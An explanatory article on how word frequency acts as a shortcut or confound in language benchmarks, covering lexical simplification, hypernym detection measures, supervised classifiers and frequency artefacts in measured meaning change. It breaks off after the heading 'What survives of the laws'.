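# Word frequency and other shortcuts in language benchmarks

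## What a shortcut is and why word frequency so often provides one

A language benchmark is a set of test items with known answers. Researchers use it to measure how well a computer system handles some aspect of language, such as telling which of two words is more general or noticing that a word has changed its meaning. The score is informative only if a system needs that ability to answer correctly. Sometimes the correct answers happen to correlate with a simple property of the words, and a system that tracks this property can score well with little or none of the ability. A rule that relies on such a property is a shortcut. In tests about words, the property is very often frequency, the number of times a word occurs in a large body of text.

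### A contest that a word count nearly won

SemEval is a recurring series of contests for language-processing systems. *SemEval-2012 Task 1* (Specia, Jauhar and Mihalcea, 2012) describes a task on lexical simplification, the replacement of difficult words with easier ones. Each item gave systems a sentence with a gap and a list of words that would all fit it, which they had to rank from simplest to hardest. One sentence was about a boy of twelve, and the candidates were *intelligent*, *clever*, *smart* and *bright*.

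Five fluent but non-native speakers of English ranked every list in the 1,710 test sentences, and the organisers averaged their ranks to produce the correct rankings. In the organisers' example, four annotators ranked *clear* first, second, first and fourth, so its average rank is 2, which places it ahead of *bright* at 2.5. The organisers scored systems with a version of kappa, a measure of agreement based on how often the system and the averaged ranking put a pair of words in the same order, corrected for chance agreement. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

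For comparison, the organisers also scored a simple rule that ranks the candidate words by how often they appear in a huge collection of web text, with the most common word ranked as the simplest. The rule ignores the sentence. Five teams entered nine systems, and only one system scored higher than the rule.

| Ranking | Kappa against the averaged human ranking |
|---|---|
| SimpLex (best system) | .496 |
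| Frequency rule | .471 |
| SimpRank | .471 |
| ANNLOR-simple | .465 |
| SimpRankLight | .449 |
| Other five systems | .405 down to −.082 |
| Random order | .013 |

The SimpRank entry added up a word's web frequency, its frequency in two other collections, the inverse of its length and its number of dictionary senses. Its results matched those of the plain frequency rule to three decimal places on every measure the organisers published. The web counts are enormous, so they probably outweighed everything else in the sum.

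The frequency rule also scored higher than the average agreement between two annotators, which was .398. But this comparison favors the rule, because it was scored against the average ranking of five people, which is steadier than any one person's ranking. The two annotators who agreed best reached .52.

A more serious problem is that a good score on this task is weak evidence that a system can judge simplicity in context, even though the organisers wanted to encourage systems that take context into account. They expected the same words to be ranked differently in different sentences, and the human rankings did differ in 139 of the 242 pairs of test sentences that shared a target word and candidates. A frequency count gives the same order for both sentences in a pair, so it must be wrong at least once in each of those 139 pairs, but it still came joint second.

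It is debatable whether frequency is a cheat here. Johannsen, Martínez and colleagues (2012), in *EMNLP@CPH*, found that frequency had the strongest correlation with simplicity of any feature they tried (.33, against −.26 for word length). They had entered two of the systems that lost to the frequency rule. They wondered whether, for a reader of normal ability, a simple word might just be one the reader has met many times. If so, counting how often a word occurs is a fair way to measure simplicity. But they also pointed out that a common word with an odd spelling may not be simple for someone who reads poorly. The frequency rule can therefore be a sound method or a shortcut, depending on what the people who report the score say it shows.

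### The basic terms

A *gold label* is the answer that a benchmark counts as correct. In the simplicity task, the gold labels were the averaged rankings, and in a yes-or-no test they would be the correct yes or no answers. Gold labels are usually based on human judgments, so they reflect the disagreements among the people who made them.

*Corpus frequency* is how often a word occurs in a body of text, the corpus. A few words make up a large part of any text while most words are rare, so researchers usually work with the logarithm of the count. The *Zipf value*, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, is the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. A word that occurs once per million words has a Zipf value of 3, and one that occurs a hundred times per million has a value of 5. According to *The Children and Young People’s Books Lexicon (CYP-LEX)*, a British database,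 the scale runs from about 1 for very rare words to 7 for words like *the* and *have*.

For example, Jiang and Siew (2026), in *Word frequency and contextual diversity measures for Singapore English*, counted 139,858 uses of *lah*, a particle that speakers put at the end of a sentence to reassure or soften, in 31.2 million words of recorded Singapore speech. That is roughly 4,470 uses per million words, which has a base-10 logarithm of 3.65. Adding 3 converts this to the logarithm of uses per billion words, 6.65. Their formula also adds 1 to every count so that a word with no occurrences still gets a value (1.50 in this corpus).

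A *word vector* is a list of numbers that represents a word by the contexts in which it occurs. In a toy version with two numbers, the first could count how often the word appears near *drink* and the second how often it appears near *road*. Suppose *coffee* gets (8, 1), *tea* gets (4, 1) and *lorry* gets (1, 8). *Cosine distance* compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 minus their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is about .01 for *coffee* and *tea*, and about .75 for *coffee* and *lorry*. Cosine distance does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so it does not matter that *tea* has about half the counts of *coffee*. Frequency still affects the comparison, because a vector based on five occurrences is a much noisier estimate than one based on five thousand.

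A language model predicts words by giving each one a probability based on its context. A word's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of that probability. After "She stirred her coffee with a", a model might give *spoon* a probability of 1/2 and *chisel* 1/1024. In base 2, their surprisals are 1 and 10.

A *confound* is a variable that correlates with what a test should measure, so a score may reflect either. In a test where a system must separate English words of French origin from words of Old English origin, length is a confound because the French ones are longer on average. The rule "answer French if the word has more than six letters" is a *shortcut* that relies on this confound. The confound is in the data whether or not a system uses it.

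### Why frequency goes with meaning

Word frequency can cause problems because it is related to what words mean. Common words also tend to be short, partly because speakers clip the words they use most, as *telephone* became *phone*. Frequency and length are hard to separate, even deliberately. *SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE* (Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen, 2024) sorted English words into ten frequency bands to compare three-letter with five-letter words within each band, but one band had no three-letter words.

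Common words also tend to be general. A speaker can call a rose, a tulip or an orchid a flower, so *flower* is used for all of them. This tendency has many exceptions (*car* is more common than *vehicle*), but a shortcut is useful if it works more often than chance. If the more general word is also the more common one in seven out of ten pairs, a model that always picks the more common word as the more general one scores 70%, while guessing scores 50%.

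Words with more senses also tend to be more frequent, because each sense adds its own occurrences to the total. *Run*, for example, can describe what people, engines, taps, noses and companies do. Frequent use probably also leads to more senses, since a word that everyone uses has more chances to acquire a new one. Familiarity has the most direct link to frequency, because people get to know words by encountering them. Many of the things researchers want to test, including generality, difficulty, novelty and change of meaning, are therefore closely related to word frequency, which is easy to count.

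Frequency also affects the systems themselves. Common words have better-estimated vectors, and language models on average assign them higher probability than rare words. Frequency is troublesome because it can therefore be related to both the benchmark's answers and the system's outputs.

### Giving answers away, or only making items easier

Word frequency can distort a benchmark in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a *label confound*, frequency correlates with the correct answer, so someone who knew only the words' frequencies could guess better than chance, as in the simplicity task. In a *difficulty confound*, frequency correlates with how hard an item is but does not reveal the answer.

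The Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) illustrate the difficulty confound. Each puzzle gives three clues to a single word, with no options to choose from. One has clues for a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink like eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer. Van Noord and Voors tested 27 model set-ups on 200 puzzles, and accuracy ranged from 5.1% to 88.8%. Each puzzle also had three human answers. They then looked up how often each correct answer occurs in a corpus of a million sentences of Dutch news.

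Van Noord and Voors found that puzzles with common answers were easier. Answer frequency had a Spearman correlation of .45 with the models' average accuracy and .34 with human success. Spearman correlations compare the order of the items on two measures and run from −1 to 1. No other property they checked correlated as strongly with model accuracy. But a correlation of .45 corresponds to only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks (.45 squared is .20), and they conclude that simple properties leave most of the difficulty unexplained.

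None of this helps a system that has only a frequency list. If it answered every puzzle with the most common Dutch word, it would get almost all of them wrong. At most, frequency might help a solver choose between two candidates that seem to fit, because van Noord and Voors's filters favoured familiar words.

A difficulty confound can spoil a comparison. Suppose a model scores 60% on puzzles with everyday answers and 40% on a new set whose answers are rarer. The drop may have nothing to do with the kind of reasoning the new set was supposed to test. People also do worse with rarer words, even on much simpler tasks. When Singaporean listeners decided whether a sound was a real word, Jiang and Siew found that each additional Zipf point went with responses about 14 milliseconds faster and 24% higher odds of a correct answer, even after they controlled for how familiar people rated the word.

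A quick way to tell which problem a benchmark has is to answer its items with a rule that uses only word frequency. If the rule beats chance, frequency is confounded with the labels. If it does not, but systems do better on common words than on rare ones, frequency is confounded with difficulty. A benchmark can easily have both problems.

### Three correlations

For a label confound, the question is how much of a system's score frequency can account for. Three correlations are needed:

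- *a*, between frequency and the gold labels
- *b*, between frequency and the system's output
- *c*, between the system's output and the gold labels

Where a benchmark scores by correlation, *c* is the published score. The value of *a* shows whether a shortcut is available, and *b* shows whether the system's output moves with frequency. Frequency can account for a good score only if *a* and *b* are both well away from zero. The organisers of a 2020 contest on meaning change chose test words of similar frequency, which is an attempt to reduce *a* and does not change *b*.

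The partial correlation combines the three. It is the correlation between output and gold labels that remains after removing the linear effect of frequency from both:

partial correlation = (*c* − *a* × *b*) / √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²))

The product *a* × *b* is the correlation we would expect if the system's outputs and the gold labels were related only through frequency. The denominator rescales what is left after subtracting this product, because the outputs and the labels both vary less once the part due to frequency is removed.

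If *a* = .5, *b* = .7 and *c* = .6, frequency alone would produce a correlation of .5 × .7 = .35. Subtracting that from .6 leaves .25. Dividing .25 by the denominator, √(.75 × .51) ≈ .62, gives about .40. So a system with a published score of .6 has a correlation of about .40 after controlling for frequency. If the published score had been .35, the remaining correlation would have been zero.

The formula removes only a straight-line relationship with frequency. If very rare and very common words both depart from that line, some of the effect of frequency will remain after the correction. The formula can also remove too much. If words are simpler partly because people meet them often, removing frequency from a simplicity score also removes some of the simplicity it is meant to measure.

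### Frequency in which corpus?

Every word frequency figure is an estimate from some corpus, and corpora differ. *Lah* is among the most common words in Singapore speech but does not exist in American English. Frequencies also differ between corpora from the same country. *HelexKids*, a frequency database for Greek-speaking schoolchildren, cites correlations of .76 and .69 between word frequencies in a database of British children's reading and those in the subtitles of two British children's television channels. The best corpus is the one closest to the language that the reader, listener or system has encountered. Jiang and Siew found that counts from Singapore speech predicted Singaporeans' responses better than counts from British or American subtitles did, except that the American counts better predicted reaction times to words spoken in an American accent.

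The natural place to count word frequencies for a language model is its own training data, but for most large models nobody outside the company can do that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found training data to be among the most opaque topics. Legislation has changed little so far. California has required a summary of training data since January 2026, but OpenAI's lists only broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data, according to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026). Downloadable models are little better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases and finds that none comes with the full data recipe, though it also mentions a Swiss public consortium that did release its training data. Researchers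 therefore use other text as a stand-in, which is why Akhbari and colleagues took their frequencies from Google Books.

Using a stand-in for the training data makes the partial correlation too high, so a system with no ability can appear to have some. Suppose a system outputs only the word frequencies in its own training data, and these correlate at .5 with the gold labels. Controlling for the true counts would leave none of that correlation. Now suppose the researcher's corpus correlates at only .75 with the training data, and the mismatch is unrelated to the labels. Then *a* falls to .375, *b* is .75 and *c* is still .5, and the formula gives a partial correlation of .36. Even with a corpus that correlates at .9, it gives .24.

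## Which word is the more general one

Cod is a kind of fish, so linguists call *fish* the *hypernym* (the more general term) and *cod* the *hyponym* (the more specific one). Programs that recognise this relation can help to build taxonomies, or to work out that someone who bought cod bought fish. In the simplest version of the task, the system is given two nouns, one of which is a kind of the other, and only has to pick the more general one, so guessing scores 50%.

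Common words tend to be general, so choosing the more frequent of two words should identify the more general one more often than guessing. In *Characterising Measures of Lexical Distributional Similarity*, Weeds, Weir and McCarthy (2004) tried to predict which noun was more general in 20,415 pairs from WordNet, a large hand-built database of English word meanings, using the contexts in which the two nouns occur. They were right for 71% of the pairs. Choosing the more frequent noun was right for 70%.

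Weeds and colleagues took this near tie as support for a link between general meaning, varied contexts and high frequency. The near tie also suggests that the contexts may have added almost no information beyond word counts. But their choice of nouns probably helped the frequency rule. They used the 1,000 most frequent nouns and the 1,000 ranked 3,001 to 4,000, so any pair that mixed the two groups differed greatly in frequency.

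### Four measures of generality

Researchers later developed several measures that compare words' contexts without training on labelled pairs. Each starts from word vectors made of plain counts of nearby words.

*WeedsPrec* rests on the idea that a general word can appear wherever a specific one can, and in other places too. It calculates how much of word *x*'s use falls in contexts that it shares with word *y*:

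WeedsPrec(*x*, *y*) = (*x*'s counts in contexts shared with *y*) / (all of *x*'s counts)

The measure is calculated in both directions, and *x* is the hyponym if WeedsPrec(*x*, *y*) is the larger result. Here are some invented counts for *cod* and *fish*:

| Nearby word | *cod* | *fish* |
|---|---|---|
| eat | 5 | 30 |
| catch | 3 | 20 |
| swim | 1 | 20 |
| batter | 1 | 0 |
| tank | 0 | 15 |
| river | 0 | 15 |
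| Total | 10 | 100 |

The two words share *eat*, *catch* and *swim*. WeedsPrec(*cod*, *fish*) is (5 + 3 + 1)/10 = .90, and WeedsPrec(*fish*, *cod*) is (30 + 20 + 20)/100 = .70. The measure correctly identifies *cod* as the hyponym. But *tank* may be missing from the contexts of *cod* only because there are just ten observations of *cod*. A word that occurs more often has a longer list of contexts, which is more likely to include the contexts of a rarer word.

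The same effect gives a wrong answer when the specific word is the more common one. Suppose *car* occurs 50 times near *drive*, 35 times near *park* and 15 times near *wash*, while *vehicle* occurs 6 times near *drive* and 4 times near *park*. All of *vehicle*'s contexts are also contexts of *car*, so its WeedsPrec score is 1.00. Only 85% of *car*'s counts are in shared contexts, so its score is 0.85. The word with the higher score is taken to be the more specific one, which makes a vehicle a kind of car.

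Lenci and Benotto (2012), in *Identifying hypernyms in distributional semantic spaces*, proposed a measure called *invCL*. They reasoned that if *animal* is a hypernym of *lion*, many contexts of *lion* should also be contexts of *animal*, and many contexts of *animal* should not be contexts of *lion*. Their measure combines both conditions:

CDE(*x*, *y*) = (sum of the smaller of the two counts in each shared context) / (all of *x*'s counts)

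invCL(*x*, *y*) = √(CDE(*x*, *y*) × (1 − CDE(*y*, *x*)))

For the invented counts, CDE(*cod*, *fish*) is 9/10 and CDE(*fish*, *cod*) is 9/100. That makes invCL about .90 with *cod* as the hyponym and about .09 with *fish*.

Some algebra shows that invCL's choice of direction depends only on the totals. Let *S* be the sum of the smaller counts, which is the same in both directions, and let *n*ₓ and *n*ᵧ be the two words' totals. When we square the two invCL values and subtract one from the other, the terms containing *S*² cancel:

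invCL(*x*, *y*)² − invCL(*y*, *x*)² = *S*/*n*ₓ − *S*/*n*ᵧ

If the words share any context, this is positive exactly when *x* has the smaller total. With raw counts, a word's total is roughly proportional to its frequency, so invCL almost always picks the rarer word as the hyponym.

invCL can still be useful, because Lenci and Benotto designed it to find a noun's hypernyms among other related words, for instance to rank *animal* above *lizard* as a match for *alligator*. That task depends on the size of the score as well as on which direction scores higher. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, invCL gave hypernyms .40 and sister terms like *lizard* .38, while ordinary cosine similarity gave hypernyms .23 and sister terms .79.

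*SLQS Row* uses entropy, which measures how evenly a word's occurrences are spread over its contexts. General words should have higher entropy because they occur in more varied contexts. If *p* is the share of a word's counts in one context, its entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over all its contexts. The score is:

SLQS Row(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *H*(*x*)/*H*(*y*)

A positive score indicates that *x* is the hyponym. In the example, *cod* has an entropy of 1.69 bits and *fish* 2.27, so the score is .26. Frequency matters here too, because a word with ten observed contexts cannot have an entropy above log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a word with a hundred can reach 6.6.

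*Chasing Hypernyms in Vector Spaces with Entropy* (Santus, Lenci and colleagues, 2014) introduced the original *SLQS*, a second-order measure because it uses the contexts of a word's contexts. *E*(*x*) is the median entropy of the context words most strongly associated with *x*, and the score is 1 − *E*(*x*)/*E*(*y*). If the median is 6 for *cod* and 8 for *fish*, the score is 1 − 6/8 = .25, which is positive, so *cod* is the hyponym. The idea is that *cod* occurs with specialised words like *batter*, while *fish* occurs with words like *eat* that are used in many contexts.

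SLQS uses the same number of context words for every target, so a frequent word gets no direct advantage from having more contexts. *Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2017) found that the entropy of a word and the entropy of its contexts correlated at .45 at most, so the two versions of SLQS measure rather different things.

### How the measures compare with a word count

*More than just Frequency?* (Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, 2021) tested all four measures against two simple rules. One picks the rarer word as the hyponym, and the other picks the longer word.

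Their noun pairs came from WordNet, its German counterpart GermaNet and four smaller English benchmarks: BLESS, EVALution, Lenci/Benotto and Weeds. They counted words in web text, using 1.9 billion words of English and 880 million of German. A context was any noun, verb or adjective within ten words of the target in the same sentence, and SLQS used the 50 strongest contexts. They identified compounds by checking whether one word in a pair contained the other, as *lapdog* contains *dog*, and separated them out.

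The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method got right.

| Pairs | Number | Length | Frequency | WeedsPrec | invCL | SLQS Row | SLQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, non-compounds | 106,397 | 47.26 | 73.19 | 72.22 | 72.97 | 71.82 | 65.05 |
| WordNet, compounds | 3,366 | 94.65 | 92.81 | 92.93 | 92.84 | 93.02 | 74.66 |
| GermaNet, non-compounds | 102,714 | 56.14 | 73.66 | 74.01 | 73.92 | 74.40 | 70.38 |
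| GermaNet, compounds | 35,963 | 99.41 | 98.78 | 98.87 | 98.78 | 98.79 | 90.15 |
| BLESS | 1,337 | 23.19 | 62.30 | 57.52 | 63.05 | 58.56 | 71.80 |
| EVALution | 606 | 34.86 | 68.96 | 64.22 | 68.86 | 55.91 | 59.63 |
| Lenci/Benotto | 1,747 | 52.42 | 76.48 | 77.02 | 76.48 | 71.27 | 62.66 |
| Weeds | 1,117 | 44.76 | 76.63 | 74.22 | 76.45 | 72.43 | 65.71 |

The frequency rule beats all four measures on WordNet non-compounds, EVALution and Weeds. On every other set except BLESS, it comes within one percentage point of the best measure. invCL stays within one percentage point of the frequency rule on every set, as expected from the algebra.

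SLQS beats frequency only on BLESS, by 9.5 points, and BLESS is an unusual dataset. It pairs 200 concrete nouns with related words. Shwartz and colleagues counted only 129 different hypernyms in the 1,185 hypernym pairs they used for testing, many of them very general words like *animal* and *object*. A measure that rates a few such words as general will get many pairs right. On Weeds, whose hypernyms are more varied and specific, SLQS scores about 11 points below frequency.

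Word length is also a shortcut in BLESS. The rule that the longer word is the hyponym gets only 23.19% of pairs right, so the opposite rule would get up to 76.81%, depending on how many pairs have words of equal length. That could beat SLQS. A simple rule that scores far below chance is as clear a sign of a confound as one that scores far above it.

### Whether the methods make the same mistakes

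Two methods can get similar scores without working in the same way. If each is right on 73% of pairs but they never make the same mistake, they agree on only 46% of them. Bott and colleagues therefore looked at the individual decisions in three ways.

They first calculated the *simple matching coefficient*, the share of pairs on which two methods choose the same word as the hypernym. Two unrelated methods that are each right 73% of the time would agree on about 61% of pairs by chance. On the non-compound pairs in both languages, WeedsPrec, invCL and SLQS Row agreed closely with the frequency rule and with each other. SLQS agreed with them less, and choices based on word length were very different.

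The second analysis sorted the pairs by the hypernym's frequency minus the hyponym's and divided them into ten equal groups. The hypernym was more frequent throughout the first seven groups. In the eighth, some hyponyms were more frequent, and in the last two the hyponym was the more frequent word, as with *car* and *vehicle*.

The way the pairs are sorted makes the frequency rule right in the first seven groups and wrong in the last two. WeedsPrec, invCL and SLQS Row followed almost the same pattern. They were nearly perfect in the first seven groups, got worse in the eighth and were mostly wrong in the ninth and tenth. Their overall accuracy of about 72% averages near-perfect results on one kind of pair with below-chance results on another. If WordNet had contained more pairs like *car* and *vehicle*, their scores would have been much lower.

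SLQS and word length did worse than the other methods in the first seven groups but better in the last two.

The third analysis checked how many of the roughly 28,500 WordNet pairs that the frequency rule got wrong each method got right. SLQS and word length corrected many more of these errors than WeedsPrec, invCL or SLQS Row did. But random guessing would correct half of them, so correcting many errors doesn't by itself show that a method works. Word length corrected many even though its accuracy on all the WordNet pairs was below chance. SLQS is more likely to contain useful information, because it also gets 65% of all the pairs right.

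### When one word contains the other

A different shortcut works for compounds, which is to pick the shorter word as the more general one. A compound usually names a kind of whatever its last part names, as a lapdog is a kind of dog, and it is always longer than that part. This length rule gets 94.65% of the WordNet compounds and 99.41% of the GermaNet compounds right without using a corpus. Its mistakes include pairs like *selection* and *election*, where one word contains the other by coincidence and the longer word is more general.

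The frequency rule scores higher on compounds than on other pairs, so mixing the two can inflate a score. Compounds make up about 3% of the English pairs but 26% of the German ones. If Bott and colleagues had combined all the GermaNet pairs, the frequency rule would have scored about 80% instead of 73.66%. German would then have looked easier than English, even though scores for the two languages differ by less than half a point on non-compounds.

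### Learning which words are typical categories

Supervised systems, which learn from labelled pairs, usually have a harder task. They must decide whether the relation holds at all, accepting (*cat*, *animal*) and rejecting (*cat*, *fruit*). Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, found that such systems mostly learned which words are typical categories and largely ignored whether the two words in a pair were related.

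They first trained classifiers that were given only the second word in each pair. These could learn, for example, that pairs ending in *animal* were usually correct. On BLESS they scored .960 on F1, a measure that combines the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are accepted. Classifiers that were also given information about both words' contexts scored the same. On four other datasets, the extra information added 7 to 16 points.

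Levy and colleagues then kept the training and test data from sharing any words, to stop classifiers from memorising them. The best score on BLESS fell to .665, but a classifier given only the second word's vector still scored .637. On four of the five datasets, ignoring the first word lowered the score by less than five points. The classifiers could still recognise an unfamiliar category word because such words occur in typical contexts, for example after *any* or *other*, or before *such* and *including*.

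They also built mismatched pairs like (*banana*, *animal*) by combining words from different correct pairs. Across their experiments, classifiers accepted mismatched pairs at about .935 times the rate for correct pairs. So a classifier that accepted 80% of the correct pairs would accept about 75% of the mismatched ones.

This happens because a linear classifier calculates one number from the first word's vector and another from the second's, then adds them. *Banana* scores well as a member of some category and *animal* scores well as a category, so the total is high. It doesn't depend on whether a banana is an animal. When Levy and colleagues added a term for the similarity between the two words, the ratio fell from .935 to .618, but overall performance improved only slightly.

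Shwartz and colleagues confirmed the problem with a similar test on BLESS. Their best supervised system had to rank hypernym pairs above random pairs, and it scored .995 out of 1 on the quality of its top 100. When they added 139 switched pairs, such as (*rifle*, *animal*) and (*salmon*, *weapon*), to the random ones, the score fell to .575, and the system classified 121 of the switched pairs as hypernym pairs. The score of the best unsupervised measure, which combines WeedsPrec with cosine similarity, rose from .818 to .882.

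The two groups disagree about how much of this is memorisation. Shwartz and colleagues also separated the training and test vocabularies, but their systems' scores did not fall sharply. They suggest the earlier systems did badly partly because they had too little training data, since Levy's team had discarded about half of each dataset and used only half of the rest for training. They think the systems learn which regions of the vector space contain category words, so that learning about *device* helps with *appliance*. If so, separating the vocabularies prevents a system from memorising particular words but does not force it to compare the two words in a pair.

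This shortcut depends on how often a word appears as the general term (the hypernym) in the dataset, which can be high even if the word is not especially common in ordinary text. In the BLESS pairs that Shwartz and colleagues counted, each hypernym appeared about nine times on average. Choosing words that are equally common in ordinary text would not remove the shortcut.

### Language models

According to *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), WordNet hypernyms are on average much more frequent than hyponyms, and newer models may also use this pattern when they judge whether a statement with a specific verb implies one with a more general verb.

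*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) tested semantic knowledge directly and found only a weak link with word frequency. Six models (two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3) and 48 people completed phrases like "a robin is a kind of". The test covered six relations, including hypernymy, hyponymy and opposites. People's first answers were acceptable 90% of the time for opposites and between 54% and 75% for the other relations. The best models reached 57% for opposites but typically only about 30% for the rest.

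Cao and colleagues then compared the models' scores on each item with the frequencies of the words involved. The median correlations were below .30 for every model, so the researchers concluded that the frequency of single words is unlikely to be the decisive factor in learning these relations.

This does not conflict with the results of Bott and colleagues, because the tasks are different. The models had to produce a word, not choose between two, so the correlations show whether items with common words were easier, not whether frequency reveals which word in a pair is more general. The test also used only nouns in the vocabularies of all six models, which excludes many rare words. This narrower range of frequencies probably weakened the correlations.

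Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, came closer to testing direction. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the relation between two words from the internal activations of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They then swapped the words in each test pair, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa. A probe that had learned the direction of the relation should do equally well on the original and swapped pairs.

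Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points for pairs that started as hypernym pairs and by 24 to 29 points for pairs that started as hyponym pairs. Even Llama's accuracy on the hyponym pairs dropped from 89% to 65%. Accuracy on unrelated pairs, whose label does not change, fell by at most 4 points. Diera and Scherp conclude that the models represent direction asymmetrically.

However, swapping the words cannot detect a frequency shortcut. Swapping *dog* and *animal* also swaps their frequencies, so a probe that treated the more common word as the general one would still pass the test. Detecting that shortcut would require pairs like *car* and *vehicle*, where the more specific word is more common.

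## Measuring meaning change in a corpus where no meaning changed

In the hypernym tests, word frequency correlated with the correct answers. In research on how word meanings change, frequency can also distort the measurement, making rare words seem to change faster than common ones even when neither has changed. Researchers discovered this by measuring change in text where no meanings could have changed.

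### Two laws of meaning change

Researchers usually measure a change in a word's meaning by comparing its vector from one period with its vector from another. In the early 20th century *broadcast* referred to scattering seed, and later it meant transmitting radio and television signals. Its contexts changed, so the cosine distance between its early and late vectors is large. A word that kept the same contexts should have a distance close to 0.

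Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, applied this measure to six collections of text in English, French, German and Chinese. They trained a separate set of vectors for each decade. Sets trained separately can differ by an arbitrary rotation, so they first rotated each decade's vectors to match the next decade's as closely as possible, a step called *alignment*. They then used a regression to estimate how the distance each word moved varied with its frequency and number of senses.

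They proposed two laws based on the results. According to the *law of conformity*, frequent words change more slowly. According to the *law of innovation*, words with more senses change faster than equally frequent words with fewer senses. In every dataset, the coefficient for frequency was negative (−1.24 to −.30) and the coefficient for senses was positive (.08 to .53).

Hamilton and colleagues estimated how many senses a word has by checking how often its neighbours also occur near each other, rather than by counting senses in a dictionary. *Mail* and *letter* both occur near *postage* and often occur together, which suggests that *postage* has one sense. The neighbours of *still* rarely occur together, and the same is true of *even*. This score correlated with frequency at between .45 and .80, so it is hard to separate the law about frequency from the law about number of senses.

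They also knew that frequent words can look more stable than they are, because their contexts are better estimated. For this reason they used word2vec, which learns vectors by predicting nearby words, and started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors.

### Shuffled decades and a single year

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, proposed a stricter test. A law of meaning change should hold in real historical text and disappear, or at least weaken, in a *control condition*, which is data built to contain no meaning change.

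They drew 10 million five-word fragments of English fiction from Google Books for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them by decade. For one control, they shuffled the fragments across the decades, so that every "decade" contained a mixture of the whole century. For the other, they drew 30 random samples of 10 million fragments from the 250 million available for 1999. A word's "change" in this same-year control was the average distance between its vectors from different samples.

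They measured change at three stages of processing. The first used raw counts of nearby words. The second used *PPMI* (positive pointwise mutual information), which replaces each count with the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, and sets negative values to zero. The third used *SVD* (singular value decomposition) to compress each word's list of PPMI values into 300 numbers.

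| Vectors | Correlation between frequency and "change" within 1999 |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | −.915 |
| PPMI | −.295 |
| PPMI compressed with SVD | −.793 |

Words do not change meaning between two random samples of the same year's fiction. Yet in measurements based on raw counts, a word's frequency almost entirely determined how much its meaning seemed to have changed. Word2vec and SVD gave similar results.

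Dubossarsky and colleagues then used the SVD vectors to compare the real century of text with the shuffled one. Average change was higher in the real corpus, as expected, but still clearly above zero in the shuffled one. The correlation between change and frequency was nearly the same in both, at −.748 in the real corpus and −.747 in the shuffled corpus.

They also fitted a regression to the 10,000 most frequent words:

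change = β₀ + β_f × frequency + *z* + error

Here β₀ is a constant, β_f is the effect of frequency, and *z* is a separate adjustment for each word, because the same word appears in many decades of the data. Change and frequency are both logarithms, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The estimate of β_f was −.91 in the real corpus and −.75 in the shuffled one. Frequency explained 67% of the variance in the real corpus and 56% in the shuffled one. The simple correlations showed no such gap between the corpora, but most of the effect still appears in text without any change over time.

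### Why rare words seem to change

Suppose a word occurs near *drink* half the time and near *road* half the time, and this never changes. One sample of four occurrences might split 3 to 1, and another might split 1 to 3. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine distance of .40. With 400 occurrences per sample, an equally unlucky pair would give (210, 190) and (190, 210), which have a distance of only .005.

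Averaging over all possible samples does not remove the problem, because cosine distance can't be negative here, so the errors never cancel out. For this word, the expected distance between two samples is .50 when each contains one occurrence, .27 with two, .17 with four and about .01 with a hundred.

Dubossarsky and colleagues proved a general version of this. Take two independent samples of a word's vector and scale both to length 1. The squared gap between them is then exactly twice their cosine distance. But the expected squared gap between two independent samples is also twice the total variance of the vector's entries. So the two quantities must be equal:

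expected cosine distance = sum of the variances of the vector's entries

With one occurrence of the example word, the vector is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each entry has a variance of 1/4, and the two variances add up to the .50 given above. This result holds for every kind of word vector, so a measured distance is evidence of change only if it exceeds the sampling noise.

For count vectors, they showed that this noise depends on word frequency. They treated a word's *n* observed contexts as *n* independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities, and wrote the expected similarity of two samples as a series. The first term does not depend on *n* and the next one grows with *n*, so the expected distance falls as a word becomes more frequent. The proof is approximate because it uses only these terms, but the exact values for the example word follow the same pattern.

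A similar argument applies to words with several senses. If the example word gained a second, equally common sense with two contexts of its own, it would have four equally likely contexts instead of two, and the expected distance between two single occurrences would rise from .50 to .75. The proof holds under certain conditions, for instance when the senses are about equally common and share few contexts. Sampling noise in count vectors can therefore produce both of Hamilton and colleagues' laws without any change of meaning.

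### Why compression brings the problem back

PPMI greatly weakened the link with frequency, and SVD restored it. To find out why, Dubossarsky and colleagues measured the distance between each word's PPMI vector and its compressed version. Compression distorted rare words more than frequent ones. SVD keeps the 300 dimensions that best reproduce the whole table of PPMI values, and rare words probably have little influence on which dimensions those are. When SVD compresses two samples separately, it can distort a rare word's vector by a large amount and in a different way in each sample, which moves the two vectors apart.

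Uncompressed PPMI had the weakest frequency bias, but that does not make it the best choice, because it was apparently also the worst at finding real changes. Hamilton and colleagues had looked at a small sample, the ten English words that each method ranked as most changed between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged seven of word2vec's ten words to be real changes of meaning, four of SVD's and only one of PPMI's, whose list included *know*, *got* and *would*.

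### What survives of the laws

The table gives the share of variance in change that each regression explained.

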